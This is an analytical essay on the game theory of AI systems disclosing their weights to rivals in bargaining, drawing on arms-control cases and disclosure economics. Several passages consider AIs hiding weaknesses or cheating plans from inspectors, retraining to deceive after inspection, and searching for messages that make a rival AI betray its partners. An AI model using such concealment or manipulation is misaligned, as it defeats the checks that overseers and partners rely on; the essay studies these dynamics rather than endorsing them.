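| AI 1's offer | AI 1 gets if AI 2 is weak (70%) | AI 1 gets if AI 2 is strong (30%) | AI 1's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.3, after a fight | 0.72 |

AI 1 does better on average with the low offer, so it accepts the risk of a fight. It would play safe only if it thought the chance of a strong opponent was above two-thirds.

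When AI 2 is strong, fighting leaves it with 0.5 and AI 1 with 0.3, and destroys the remaining 0.2. If AI 2 instead proves its strength by showing its weights, and the two agree to split that 0.2 equally, AI 2 gets 0.6 and AI 1 gets 0.4, so each gains 0.1.

If the weights also reveal a weakness, AI 1 can exploit it to gain 0.05 while inflicting a loss of 0.25 on AI 2. Without the weights, AI 1 would have to guess between two possible weaknesses, and would lose 0.1 if it guessed wrong. Guessing would lose it 0.025 on average, so it would leave AI 2 alone. With the weights, AI 1 can strike without guessing, and AI 2 ends up with 0.6 − 0.25 = 0.35, less than the 0.5 it would have got by fighting.

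If AI 2 thinks AI 1 will exploit the weakness with probability *q*, disclosure is worth 0.6 − 0.25*q* to AI 2. AI 2 should disclose only if this exceeds 0.5, which requires *q* to be below 0.4.

That may be hard to believe of a rival that gains 0.05 by exploiting what it has seen. AI 1 will strike unless it fears retaliation or overlooks the weakness, even though it would have done better if it had been unable to strike. A peaceful deal gives AI 1 0.4 and a fight gives it 0.3, so before the disclosure it would promise to leave the weakness alone, but AI 2 has no reason to trust the promise. Both of Fearon's obstacles to a bargain are present, because removing the private information about strength requires a promise that AI 1 has an incentive to break. AI 2 might be somewhat reassured if AI 1 opened its weights at the same time. DiGiovanni and Clifton use their example to argue for conditional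 disclosure, in which a party reveals information only if the other side is bound to a stated agreement.

AI 1 could try to compensate AI 2 for the expected loss with a larger share of the prize. If exploitation is certain, AI 2 needs at least 0.75 to do as well as by fighting. That leaves AI 1 with 0.25 from the prize and 0.05 from the exploitation, and the total of 0.3 is the same as it would get from a fight. AI 1 gains nothing over fighting because the exploitation destroys 0.25 − 0.05 = 0.2, as much as a fight would. When exploitation is certain, a deal can benefit both sides only if the exploitation destroys less than fighting would. AI 1 would also have to commit to the larger share before seeing AI 2's weights. If it could also exploit the weakness in a fight, then once it had seen the weights, fighting would be worth only 0.25 to AI 2, and AI 2 could no longer demand 0.75.

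### Who keeps the savings

The 40 percent threshold depends on an equal split. If AI 1 keeps all the savings, it responds to the proof of strength by offering exactly 0.5. AI 2 could have had 0.5 by fighting, so it gains nothing from disclosure, and any expected loss from exposure makes it better off not disclosing. Country 2 is in this position in DiGiovanni and Clifton's example, because country 1 makes the only offer. If AI 2 kept all the savings, it would get 0.7 from a peaceful deal, and disclosure would be worthwhile if the chance of exploitation was below 80 percent.

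An AI with little bargaining power should be the most reluctant to show its weights, even if they are no easier to exploit than anyone else's. Before showing anything, it could improve its position by getting a binding agreement on how to divide the gains from the deal.

Disclosure becomes more attractive when fighting is more destructive, so two AIs trying to avert a ruinous conflict can tolerate more exposure than two trying to avoid a lawsuit. If fighting lowers each side's payoff by 0.3 instead of 0.1, AI 1 still does slightly better by making a low offer and risking a fight (0.73 on average) than by playing safe (0.7). But a strong AI 2 now gets only 0.3 from a fight, compared with 0.6 from an equal split of the savings. Even if AI 1 is certain to exploit the weakness, AI 2 is left with 0.35, which is more than it would get by fighting, so it should disclose.

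The size of the prize matters too, because some exposure costs have nothing to do with the dispute. In an earlier illustration, a rival's getting a working copy of an AI cost the AI's owner about $20 million in lost advantage. A strong AI 2 that splits the savings equally gains a tenth of the prize by disclosing. If the rival leaves with a copy, disclosure pays only if the prize is worth more than $200 million, even if the rival never uses the copy against AI 2 directly. An AI would rarely have reason to hand over a copy to settle an ordinary commercial negotiation.

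### How much inspection a deal needs and how much it can survive

In the example, AI 2 wants to show that it is strong. An AI might instead have to show that it is keeping an agreement, which is the usual purpose of arms inspections. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) asked why states sign so few agreements to limit weapons. The world spent $2.7 trillion on its militaries in 2016, and rivals could often reach the same balance of power more cheaply by agreement than by arming. Coe and Vaynman find the usual explanation, that each state fears the other will cheat in secret, unconvincing because a state can make cheating visible by giving inspectors enough access.

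In their model, one state could arm and the other wants to prevent it. In each period, the second state either takes a costly step, such as going to war or building weapons of its own, or offers a settlement. The first state decides whether to admit inspectors and whether to accept the settlement, and may then secretly try to arm. An attempt costs *k* and succeeds with probability λ. If it succeeds, everyone finds out. If it fails, the second state detects it with probability τ, which is higher when the first state has admitted inspectors.

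The threat of losing the deal has to outweigh the temptation to cheat. Let *S* be what the first state loses if the deal ends, and let *G* be how much better off it would be with the new weapons than under punishment. Leaving out the model's discount for delay, the first state keeps its word if

[λ + (1 − λ)τ] × *S* ≥ λ*G* − *k*.

The bracket on the left is the chance that an attempt to arm is discovered, either because it succeeds or because inspectors catch it. The right side is the expected gain from trying. With λ = 0.1, *k* = 1 and *S* = 10, an attempt to get weapons worth 30 has an expected gain of 2, and a detection rate of about 11 percent is enough to deter it. If the weapons are worth 80, the expected gain is 7 and the detection rate has to be about 67 percent.

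Safe openness also has an upper limit. Inspectors who can detect more cheating also tend to learn more about where the state is vulnerable, which makes attacking it more attractive. Suppose the deal is worth 50 to the inspecting state and attacking a closed opponent is worth 40. If every 10 percentage points of detection make an attack worth 2 more, the inspecting state will honor the deal until detection reaches 50 percent and attack beyond that. A deal is then possible if deterrence needs 11 percent detection, but not if it needs 67 percent. If inspectors learned so much about the state's vulnerabilities that every 10 points made an attack worth 10 more, the upper limit would fall to 10 percent and even the deal that needs 11 percent would fail.

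Coe and Vaynman call this conflict the transparency–security trade-off. In their model, when inspection reveals nothing else of military use, a deal is always possible, however strong the temptation to cheat, and it never requires perfect detection. If a state cheats under perfect inspection, its rival sees this at once and responds as it would have without a deal. Signing therefore leaves neither side militarily worse off, and keeping the deal saves both sides the cost of the arms race.

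If AIs could read each other's weights perfectly, inspection would reveal enough to deter cheating, but it would not increase how much the inspected AI could safely reveal. In a version of the model where both states can arm and inspect each other, Coe and Vaynman find that no deal is possible if the trade-off between transparency and security is too severe for either state.

### Iraq, 1990–2003

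Iraq had no weapons of mass destruction when the United States invaded in 2003. It had suspended its programs by 1996 but planned to resume them once sanctions ended. Both countries would have been better off with a deal in which Iraq disarmed and let the United States confirm it. Coe and Vaynman, drawing heavily on Gregory Koblentz (2018), argue that Iraq could not have survived the inspections such a deal required.

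American intelligence could not fully uncover Iraq's weapons programs from outside the country. Iraq hid the extent of its nuclear program before the 1991 Gulf War and kept most of its biological weapons program hidden for years afterwards. Investigators discovered what it had concealed only after Saddam Hussein's son-in-law defected over a family dispute.

Weapons inspectors in Iraq needed wide access, including to Saddam's palaces, which were large enough to hide weapons work but were also where he lived. They also needed to question the Special Security Office, which was responsible for both concealing the weapons programs and protecting Saddam. Meanwhile, the United States was supporting efforts to overthrow him, and the CIA had penetrated the inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to coordinate with people plotting a coup.

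Almost all the visits that Iraq obstructed involved sites like these, and in captured recordings Saddam and his officials discuss the risk that inspections posed to the regime. Senior American officials took the obstruction as evidence that Iraq was hiding weapons, although some intelligence analysts pointed out that Iraq might be protecting the regime. Like the strong country in DiGiovanni and Clifton's example, Iraq would have been better off proving the truth, in its case that it was not hiding weapons, but it could not do so without showing a hostile state where to strike.

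Coe and Vaynman go further and say that without the trade-off there would have been no war. This is harder to establish, because it holds only if Washington would have left a disarmed Saddam in power. An AI should likewise ask whether its rival wants an agreement at all, because a rival that means to destroy it gains from the inspection in any case.

### Battleships, aircraft and armies between the world wars

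In the 1920s and 1930s, the Washington and London naval treaties limited the size, total tonnage and gun caliber of the great powers' large warships. The treaties did not limit aircraft or armies, and they provided for no inspections. A battleship took years to build, usually in the open, so spies and newspapers were enough to detect a serious violation. The British Admiralty expected to hear of a new battleship before long from one source or another.

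Aircraft and soldiers were harder to count. A factory that made commercial planes could switch to bombers, and a country with conscription could expand its army quickly. Inspections would have worked, as they had in Germany under the Treaty of Versailles, and France insisted on them. Britain refused because its stocks of war material had fallen dangerously low, and the Admiralty wrote that the shortages were acceptable only as long as other countries did not know about them. It also worried that France, a friendly power, would find out that Britain's promise to defend it against Germany was worth little. American officials feared that the Japanese would learn too much about the defenses of the Philippines.

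The British case illustrates a risk that the model leaves out. An AI might safely show its weakness to the rival but lose an ally that had relied on its strength.

### Cold War agreements that succeeded

In 1951, a CIA report on disarmament concluded that stricter inspections would make it harder for the Soviet Union to hide weapons but would also expose more American secrets. Coe and Vaynman found the same conflict in negotiations throughout the Cold War. American officials sometimes proposed inspections that they would have considered unsafe at home, because they were confident that the Soviets would refuse and look bad. A demand for openness is therefore weak evidence that the party making it is willing to be open too.

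Some agreements avoided the problem by limiting only what each side could observe from outside. In 1964, the United States proposed a freeze on missiles and bombers, with inspections on Soviet soil. The Soviets rejected the inspections, and American officials privately decided that they didn't want them either, partly because inspectors might learn about the design of American warheads. By the time of the first Strategic Arms Limitation Talks agreement (SALT I) in 1972, each side could reliably count the other's launchers by satellite but not its missiles, so the agreement limited launchers.

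The Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963 banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, under water and in space, but not underground, where the two sides could not agree on inspections. The Soviets did accept inspections in Antarctica, which exposed none of their military secrets.

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987, which eliminated a whole class of land-based missiles, is the most useful precedent for AIs because it required inspections. The missiles sat on mobile launchers that could move at night, so satellites were not enough to verify compliance. In the first round of talks, from 1980 to 1983, the United States demanded inspections anywhere and at any time. Some called this the "Fruit Loops" proposal because it would have let the Soviets inspect even a breakfast cereal plant. American officials later realized that it would also open U.S. stealth and radar factories to Soviet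 inspectors.

In the second round, negotiators reduced what inspectors could learn. The banned SS-20 missile and the permitted SS-25 came from the same Soviet factory and had identical first stages. American engineers built a scanner for the factory exit that measured the second stage without anyone opening the missile's canister. The scan showed whether a missile was banned and little else. The Soviets could still have hidden some violations, but both sides judged that the remaining inspections would catch enough of them. The Soviets stayed wary, and later accused the Americans of collecting images several centimeters larger than the treaty allowed.

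Soviet leaders had also changed their minds about how much inspections could hurt them. When they discussed inspections of their forces in Europe in 1986, the head of the General Staff objected that the visitors would see how weak and disorganized the divisions there were. The political leaders overruled him. They had concluded that the military was mostly protecting itself from embarrassment, and that inspections would have little effect on the balance of power. An AI's developer might resist disclosure for similar reasons, so its refusal does not prove that the weights would help a rival.

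These cases are good evidence that governments worried about exposure, because Coe and Vaynman quote internal documents as well as public statements. They are weaker evidence that the worry decided the outcome, because governments had other reasons to refuse and the Cold War cases are a handful chosen from many negotiations. Coe and Vaynman calculate that the arms races in their three settings account for almost 40 percent of world military spending over two centuries. That figure measures how important the settings were, but not how much of the spending the trade-off caused.

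Exposure can also undermine an agreement already in force. The Open Skies Treaty let its members fly reconnaissance planes over each other's territory. When the United States withdrew in 2020, one prominent argument for leaving was that Russia was using the flights to study American infrastructure, according to *Better Monitoring and Better Spying*, a study of how new technology affects arms control.

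### Goals, skills and weaknesses in the same weights

The trade-off is more severe when inspectors would also see other secrets at the same site. Coe and Vaynman compare two possible nuclear agreements. A ban on producing the material for bombs requires inspections of reactors and enrichment plants, which are large, few and often civilian. A ban on building bombs from that material could require inspections of many military bases, where states keep their other secrets. They think this helps explain why a deal to limit Iran's nuclear program allowed inspectors to closely monitor its civilian nuclear facilities but not its military bases.

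An AI's weights are more like the military base, because its goals, skills and weaknesses are spread across the same numbers. To decide whether to keep a promise, an AI has to understand what it promised, predict how the other side will respond, and compare the possible outcomes. It uses many of the same weights to haggle over a price. An inspector who wants to trace how the AI treats its promises will therefore need to study much of what makes it a good or bad negotiator. This conclusion is inferred from how networks work, and the amount of overlap could vary between networks.

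The inspector can also use its tools to study more than one subject. For example, if it can find the direction for honesty in an AI's activations, it can find the direction for fear of loss by changing the sample texts.

For some questions, no tool could separate the reassuring information from the dangerous information. Suppose AI 1 wants to know whether AI 2 will keep its word whatever anyone says to it. AI 1 has to search for a message that makes AI 2 break its word. If it finds one, it learns both that AI 2 is unreliable and how to make AI 2 betray its other partners. *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* describes the trade-off as immutable in cases like this, where the information that proves compliance is itself the vulnerability. Its example is an agreement that requires states to give inspectors the locations of their military bases, which a rival could also use as a list of targets.

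A fully reliable AI risks less from that search, since the inspector would find no such message. But the inspector would still find other weaknesses while looking. AI 2 might keep every promise and still misjudge certain offers, just as KataGo played superhuman Go but misjudged rings of stones.

An AI could try to disguise its weaknesses before the inspection. *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* points out that states can admit inspectors more safely if they can hide unrelated secrets, but inspectors will demand more access if states can also hide violations. The article predicts that most new methods of concealment will work for both. A rival that knew AI 2 could mask a weakness in its weights would have to consider that it might also have masked a plan to cheat.

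An inspector can at least examine the weights without seeing the AI's prompt, notes or passwords. DiGiovanni and Clifton suggest extending this separation with modular designs, in which a player could expose the code for its strategy without exposing its private information. Today's large networks are not divided this way. If they were, the strong AI in the numerical example could prove its strength, hide its weakness and get its 0.6.

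### Where the comparison with arms control fails

Coe and Vaynman's model leaves out information that would help the inspected state, because the state would have published it anyway. A strong AI may be unable to publish proof of its strength separately, because that proof is in the same weights as its weaknesses. Showing the weights would then prove both its strength and its compliance. The model counts only the second benefit, so it may underestimate what a strong AI gains from disclosure.

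The model also assumes that a rival state can use what it learns from an inspection only in a war or an arms race. Both take a lot of resources, so a state can reveal a little without consequence as long as its rival still gains more from peace than from attacking. A rival AI can exploit a small insight with much less effort by using it to get a slightly better price, and the victim may never notice. Exposure can therefore harm an AI long before it would provoke an attack, and the amount an AI can safely reveal is probably smaller than the model implies.

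Arms inspectors look for something a state does, such as building missiles, so they have to keep coming back. An AI's weights can show how it is disposed to act in situations that have not yet arisen, so one inspection might be enough until the weights change. Fewer inspections would give the inspector fewer chances to learn something else. An AI that keeps learning would lose this advantage because its weights would keep changing.

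Negotiators can also adjust an arms inspection in small steps, for example by changing how many sites inspectors visit and how much notice they give. They can't adjust a full copy of the weights this way. If a deal needs only moderate openness, an AI that hands over a copy goes far beyond that and may exceed the upper limit. Only a sealed inspection lets the two sides look for a level in between.

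AIs could have an advantage over countries in dealing with an inspector's memory. *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* observes that a host country can confiscate an inspector's notes but cannot check what the inspector remembers. Two AIs could agree to erase an AI inspector once it had delivered its verdict. But the same article is pessimistic about AI as a monitoring tool, because the inspected state would not know what the tool could infer from scraps of harmless-looking data, and the inspecting state could not reassure it without revealing how the tool works. Two AIs might have a similar problem, because proving that the inspector is safe could require one of them to reveal the inspector's own weights.

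The naval treaties limited battleships, which rivals could count, and some agreements between AIs could work the same way. Two AIs could limit something they can observe from outside, such as the construction of large data centers, which takes a long time and shows up on satellite images. Neither would have to open its weights. But a promise to share the proceeds of a joint project fairly, or not to deceive a partner, gives outsiders nothing similar to count, and an AI could break it many times before they noticed.

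## Would both sides agree to disclose?

In the dispute over the prize, only the strong AI 2 opened its weights. If both sides disclose, AI 1 is exposed too. This could make the bargain better or worse, depending on whether exploitation transfers value between the sides or destroys it.

Haggling mostly moves value from one side to the other. In the machine sale, the seller would accept 40 and the buyer would pay 100. If two AIs have read each other's limits, whichever makes the final offer in a deal like this gains 59 and leaves the other 1. Over many such deals, with each making the final offer half the time, both average 30 a deal. That is the same as if they had split every gain evenly, so equal rivals break even when each can read the other's limits.

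An attack on a weakness destroys value, because the attacker gains less than the victim loses. Suppose AI 1 has a weakness like AI 2's, so that, using the earlier figures, each can gain 0.05 by attacking the other and causing it a loss of 0.25.

| | AI 1 holds back | AI 1 attacks |
|---|---|---|
| AI 2 holds back | No change | AI 1 gains 0.05, AI 2 loses 0.25 |
| AI 2 attacks | AI 2 gains 0.05, AI 1 loses 0.25 | Each loses 0.20 |

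Attacking adds 0.05 to an AI's payoff whatever the other does, so both will attack unless something restrains them. Each will then lose 0.20, more than the 0.1 it gained from the peaceful deal. AI 2 ends up with 0.4 and AI 1 with 0.2, less than the 0.5 and 0.3 they would have had after a fight. Opening their weights to avoid that fight has put them in a prisoner's dilemma like the one between Tennenholtz's programmers.

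Still, AI 2 is slightly better off than if it had disclosed alone, because it may get the chance to attack too. If each side attacks with probability *q*, disclosure leaves each of them 0.1 − 0.2*q* better off than fighting, so both do better by disclosing as long as *q* is below 50 percent. The limit was 40 percent when only AI 2 was exposed.

### Shared vulnerability as a deterrent

With the same figures, the threat of retaliation can also deter an attack. If AI 1 attacks and AI 2 retaliates, AI 1 gains 0.05 and loses 0.25, so the attack isn't worth making. AI 1 should expect a net loss from attacking whenever the probability of retaliation exceeds 20 percent, because 0.25 times that probability is then more than 0.05.

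The threat is credible because the victim gains 0.05 by striking back. But it would gain just as much by attacking first, so it needs a reason not to. Future dealings can provide one. Suppose each AI leaves the other alone until one of them attacks, after which both attack in every round. The first attacker gains 0.05 once and then loses 0.20 in each later round. Holding back is the better choice if there is always more than a 20 percent chance of another round. If both AIs know which round will be the last, however, each will attack in that round. Expecting this, they have no reason to hold back in the round before it, or in any earlier one.

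Deterrence also fails if the first strike leaves the victim unable to retaliate. If each AI could use the other's weakness to shut it down completely, whichever struck first would be safe, so both would have reason to strike quickly, like Fearon's gunslingers. An AI could guard against this by keeping its copy of the rival's weights somewhere the rival cannot reach.

An AI could also disarm a rival by repairing its own weakness after the two exchange weights, and then attacking. Although repairs are normally defensive, this one would leave the rival exposed and unable to threaten retaliation. Two AIs that relied on deterrence would probably have to announce any change to their weights. The attacker would also risk the repair failing, since retrained adversaries beat most of the repaired Go programs.

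A victim can retaliate only if it notices the attack. An AI that loses a contest outright will notice, but one manipulated into paying slightly too much for a data centre lease may not. Deterrence therefore protects better against open attacks than against manipulation.

Disclosure also shows each AI whether the other would retaliate against an attack. An AI that wouldn't retaliate can no longer bluff, and one that certainly would doesn't have to convince its rival of that.

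DiGiovanni and Clifton give a reason to doubt that punishment works after disclosure. In their model, players threaten to punish anyone who departs from the agreed plan, and the threat generally works only if the punishers have not revealed their private information to the offender. A country that has shown inspectors its weak point can still threaten war, but the offender now knows where to hit it. DiGiovanni and Clifton make the same criticism of Peters and Szentes (2012), whose players disclose unconditionally. This leaves the punisher open to exploitation, so its threats can support fewer agreements.

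### Rivals of unequal ability

The side with the more capable AI has more to lose from being copied. In the earlier estimate, handing a copy to a rival four months behind cost the owner about $20 million. The weaker side loses almost nothing by showing its own weights, because the stronger side has little use for a worse model. The weaker side could offer to pay for the difference, but it might not be able to pay enough, because two firms with equally good AIs will compete on price. Part of the leader's lost income then goes to customers instead of to the firm that caught up.

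If both AIs disclose their weights, the better inspector learns more. Suppose AI 1 has an 80 percent chance of finding AI 2's weakness, AI 2 has a 20 percent chance of finding AI 1's, and each exploits whatever it finds.

- AI 1 expects to gain 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.04 and lose 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.05, for a net loss of 0.01.
- AI 2 expects to gain 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.01 and lose 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.20, for a net loss of 0.19.

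After adding the 0.1 that each gains from the deal, AI 1 comes out 0.09 ahead and AI 2 comes out 0.09 behind, so AI 1 would propose the exchange and AI 2 would refuse it. AI 2 can't rely on deterrence either, because its chance of finding anything to retaliate with is only 20 percent, just too low to make attacking a net loss for AI 1.

The more capable AI has more to lose from being copied, and because it is probably also the better inspector, it has more to gain from reading its rival's weights. Which side is more likely to refuse depends on the form of the exchange. A sealed inspection gives the stronger AI the advantage. If the two trade full copies, the weaker AI gets a better model than its own, and the stronger one may decide the deal isn't worth it.

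### Who goes first

If AI 2 discloses first, it alone is exposed until AI 1 follows. Once AI 1 has seen AI 2's weights, it knows that AI 2 is strong and where it is weak, and it has little to gain by keeping its side of the bargain. AI 1 could also retrain itself to exploit what it has seen, then show the new weights, which really would be the ones in use. If both AIs foresee this, neither will want to go first. Devices that make the exchange simultaneous could solve the problem.

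The two could also take turns, each showing a tenth of its weights at a time. If the damage were spread evenly, the AI that went first would never risk more than 0.025 before the other caught up. But a network's weaknesses aren't spread evenly across its weights, so a rival might learn nothing from the first nine parts, or find what it needs in the first.

Some AIs would want to disclose first. Schelling's account of commitment implies that an AI with a fixed disposition to refuse low offers does best if its rival sees that disposition before making commitments of its own. A rival might therefore be wary of an AI that volunteers to disclose first.

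### Leaks to third parties

After the two sides exchange full copies, each holds both sets of weights, so each depends on the other's security. If each side independently has a 10 percent chance of a theft in a given year, the chance that a particular AI's weights leak rises from 10 to 19 percent. A single theft also gives the thief both models.

A leak is worse than disclosure to the rival in one respect, because the thief has shown nothing in return and so neither AI can threaten to exploit the thief's weaknesses. The thief might be another AI, a criminal group or a government. If the two AIs pursue goals that people oppose, people who obtained the weights might learn how to stop them, which most humans would welcome.

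Good news can do harm when it reaches outsiders. Smith explains in *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8* that the effect on a firm depends on how its competitors react. News of an innovation that only the firm can use may discourage them, so the firm gains by publishing it, but news of high demand for a product that anyone could make attracts them. Similarly, evidence that an AI is strong because of a cheap training method would attract imitators, while evidence that its strength comes from an enormous stock of chips might deter them.

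### What a refusal reveals

A rival can still draw inferences from an AI's refusal to disclose. In 1981, the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom independently showed that if parties can prove their quality at no cost, the unraveling that failed in the example of the two countries runs to completion and everyone discloses.

In *Module 4*, a set of Duke University lecture notes, Jiang (2025) works through the steps for a firm whose value is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. For an AI, the value could represent how good a partner it is, from 0 if it is sure to cheat to 1 if it is sure to keep its word. Suppose the rival concedes exactly what it thinks the AI is worth. If nobody disclosed, the rival would treat every AI as average and concede 0.5. Every AI above 0.5 would then do better by disclosing. The remaining silent AIs would average 0.25, so those above 0.25 would disclose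 too, lowering the average to 0.125. This continues until only an AI worth 0 has nothing to gain by disclosing.

Suppose AIs below some threshold *T* stay silent. An AI exactly at the threshold must do equally well by disclosing or staying silent, so *T* must equal the average value of the AIs below it. If values are spread evenly from 0, that average is *T*/2, and *T* = *T*/2 only if *T* = 0, which leaves no AIs below the threshold.

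Jiang names two conditions for this result: the market knows the firm always has the information, and disclosure costs nothing. A refusal is less damaging if the AI might be unable to disclose, for example because its owner forbids it. Smith presents a model of this kind by Dye (1985). If a fifth of AIs cannot disclose, and the rival can't tell which, AIs that could disclose but are worth less than about 0.31 can hide among them.

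Unraveling can also fail because the rival would use the information to take all the gains from a deal. In *From Design to Disclosure*, Ali, Kleiner and Zhang (2024) study cases such as a buyer who can prove how much she values a good before the seller names a final price. Suppose her value is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, and the good costs the seller nothing. Knowing only this, the seller charges 0.5, and a buyer who values the good at 0.8 gains 0.3. If she proved her value, the seller would charge 0.8 and she would gain nothing. She prefers to stay silent, so the seller can't conclude from her silence that she is a bad customer.

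Ali and colleagues show that many outcomes are stable in such cases, from full disclosure to complete secrecy. In some of them, buyers reveal only a range that contains their value. A buyer who values the good at 0.4 would not buy at 0.5, but if she proves that her value is below 0.5, the seller charges 0.25 and both gain. An AI that opens its weights cannot reveal only a range for what it would accept.

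### When exposure has a known cost

Jovanovic (1982), in *Truthful Disclosure of Information*, and Verrecchia (1983) added a cost of disclosure, *c*. An AI now discloses only if its value minus *c* is at least what the rival concedes to a silent AI. At the threshold the two are equal:

*T* − *c* = the average value of AIs below *T*.

With values spread evenly from 0 to 1, this becomes *T* − *c* = *T*/2, so *T* = 2*c*. If exposure loses an AI 0.2, only AIs worth more than 0.4 disclose. The rest are worth 0.2 on average, so the rival concedes 0.2 to each. An AI worth 0.3 would be left with 0.3 − 0.2 = 0.1 after disclosing, which is less than the 0.2 it gets by staying silent.

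| Exposure cost | AIs that disclose | Average value of a silent AI |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | All | 0 |
| 0.1 | Those above 0.2 (80%) | 0.1 |
| 0.2 | Those above 0.4 (60%) | 0.2 |
| 0.4 | Those above 0.8 (20%) | 0.4 |
| 0.5 or more | None | 0.5 |

At a cost of 0.5 or more, even an AI worth 1 gains nothing by disclosing, and the rival learns nothing from silence.

A refusal is also weaker evidence of bad intent when disclosure is known to be risky. Suppose half of all AIs plan to cheat, and all of those refuse. If disclosure carries no risk, every honest AI discloses and a refusal proves that the AI plans to cheat. If disclosure is risky enough that 70 percent of honest AIs also refuse, a refusal raises the probability of cheating only from 50 to 59 percent. American officials who took Iraq's obstruction as a sign of hidden weapons gave too little weight to how inspections could harm Saddam.

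Even an unusually strong AI may refuse to disclose. Smith describes a model by Wagenhofer (1990) in which good news about a firm makes an outsider more likely to act against it. In some of the model's outcomes, only firms with moderately good news disclose. A very strong AI might likewise stay silent to avoid alarming other rivals or a regulator.

When disclosure takes resources, the pressure to disclose can leave AIs worse off on average. If it takes 0.2, 60 percent of them still disclose, so the average AI ends up with 0.5 − 0.12 = 0.38. If they could all have committed to secrecy, the average would have been 0.5. Jovanovic similarly concludes that businesses disclose more than is good for society, though he warns that the result may depend on his assumption that nobody can misrepresent their quality. The calculation of 0.38 also leaves out the main reason for AIs to disclose, which is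 to avoid fights. In the dispute over the prize, disclosure saved 0.2 by preventing a fight.

A fixed disclosure cost is a simplification, because a more capable AI usually has more to lose from being copied. Bertomeu, Cheynel and Hu show in *Random Disclosure Costs* (2026) that full disclosure can occur even when costs are large, as long as no party's cost exceeds its value. Suppose disclosing takes away 40 percent of an AI's value. An AI worth 1 keeps 0.6 if it discloses, which is more than the average of 0.5 it would get if everyone stayed silent. The best AIs therefore disclose, which lowers the average for those still silent and leads the next best to disclose, until every AI has disclosed and lost 40 percent of its value.

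If exposure removes 60 percent of an AI's value, even the best AI keeps only 0.4 by disclosing, and it can be stable for every AI to stay silent. But full disclosure is also stable, because if the rival assumes that any silent AI is worthless, each AI would rather keep 40 percent of its value than nothing. So what a refusal reveals depends partly on what both sides expect refusals to mean. Bertomeu and colleagues argue that the outcome with less disclosure is more plausible. A silent party could ask the rival to interpret its silence more generously, and the rival could believe it, because exactly the parties that benefit from that interpretation would make the request.

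### When the rival cannot see the cost

An AI usually knows better than its rival how much exposure would harm it. For instance, it may have searched its own weights for weaknesses, or know that its successor is almost ready. In Bertomeu and colleagues' model, each party knows how much it would lose by disclosing, but not how much the other would. The rival then can't tell whether a silent AI is a bad partner or a good one with a lot to lose.

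Suppose half of all AIs have no exposure cost and the other half have a cost of 0.4, for an average of 0.2. If the rival could tell the two halves apart, every AI in the first half would disclose, as would those above 0.8 in the second. Overall, 60 percent would disclose, the same share as when every AI has a cost of 0.2.

If the rival can't see the costs, it has to concede the same amount, *s*, to every silent AI. Costless AIs stay silent below *s*, and the others stay silent below *s* + 0.4. For *s* to equal the average value of all the silent AIs,

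*s* = [*s*² + (*s* + 0.4)²] / [2(2*s* + 0.4)].

This simplifies to *s*² = 0.08, so *s* is about 0.28. AIs with no disclosure cost now disclose above 0.28 and the others above 0.68, so the total share that discloses falls from 60 to 52 percent. Bertomeu and colleagues prove a similar result for costs that follow a bell curve. More uncertainty about costs reduces disclosure if the average cost is low enough or the uncertainty is already large enough.

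AIs with something to hide benefit when the rival doesn't know their exposure costs. An AI worth 0.1 with no exposure cost gets 0.28 by staying silent, whereas it would have to disclose and get 0.1 if the rival knew its cost. An AI worth 0.5 with an exposure cost of 0.4 loses, because it gets 0.28 by staying silent instead of the 0.4 it would get if the rival knew its cost. *Dynamic Disclosure with Uncertain Disclosure Costs* (Bird, 2018) finds the same pattern among firms, where uncertainty about costs raises the value of low-cost firms at the expense of high-cost ones. An honest but vulnerable AI would like to prove that its cost is high, but it might have to show the rival what makes it vulnerable.

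Some evidence suggests that disclosure costs vary widely. Bertomeu and colleagues applied their model to 19,060 yearly observations of whether companies published earnings forecasts. Companies often published bad news, but if they had all faced the same fixed cost, every company below the threshold would have kept quiet. In the main estimate, the standard deviation of the costs was more than twice the average cost. This estimate assumes that a company's cost is unrelated to its news, and it counts anything that makes managers reluctant to publish as a cost. The result supports the idea that outsiders can't easily see why a party stays silent, but it cannot show how large the costs would be for AIs.

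Repeated inspections complicate the choice. In Bird's model, a company that discloses once leads the market to believe that its disclosure costs are low, so the market judges any later silence more harshly. Some companies disclose even poor results to show that their disclosure costs are low, while those with high costs have more reason to stay quiet from the start. Similarly, if an AI whose weights change often accepted one inspection and refused the next, its rival would suspect that the latest update had added something to hide. The AI might refuse the first inspection so that it could refuse later ones without raising that suspicion.

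A rival that wants to learn something from a refusal can offer an inspection that does an honest AI very little harm. If AIs' values were spread evenly from 0 to 1 and each AI faced a known loss of 0.05 from being inspected, 90 percent would agree and the worst tenth would refuse.

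## Can an AI prove what matters without handing over the rest?

Conditional disclosure makes an inspection less harmful to an AI by requiring the rival to commit itself before it sees anything. The rival may still learn where the AI is weak, but it can no longer act on what it learns. Another approach is to give the rival little more than a verdict, such as "this AI will keep the agreement".

### How conditional disclosure works

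DiGiovanni and Clifton model conditional disclosure with what they call devices. A device is a set of instructions that a player locks in before the game and cannot change afterwards. The game then runs in four steps:

1. Each player learns its own private information, such as how strong it is and where its weak point lies.
2. Both players submit their devices at the same moment.
3. Each device examines the other. If the other is the agreed device, it reveals its owner's information, and if not, it reveals nothing.
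4. If the devices match, both carry out the agreed plan, which can depend on what they have just revealed. If one player submitted anything else, the other's device makes the moves that hold that player's payoff as low as possible.

In the prize dispute, the plan could give AI 2 a share of 0.6 if it is strong and 0.1 if it is weak, and forbid AI 1 to exploit the weakness. AI 1 thinks there is a 30 percent chance that AI 2 is strong, so it expects a share of 0.3 × 0.4 + 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.75, more than the 0.72 it expected from making a low offer and risking a fight. If AI 1 submits some other device, AI 2's device reveals nothing and rejects every offer, and AI 1 expects only 0.3 × 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.58 from the fight. AI 1 therefore does best by submitting the agreed device, and a strong AI 2 gets its 0.6 without having to guess how AI 1 will behave later.

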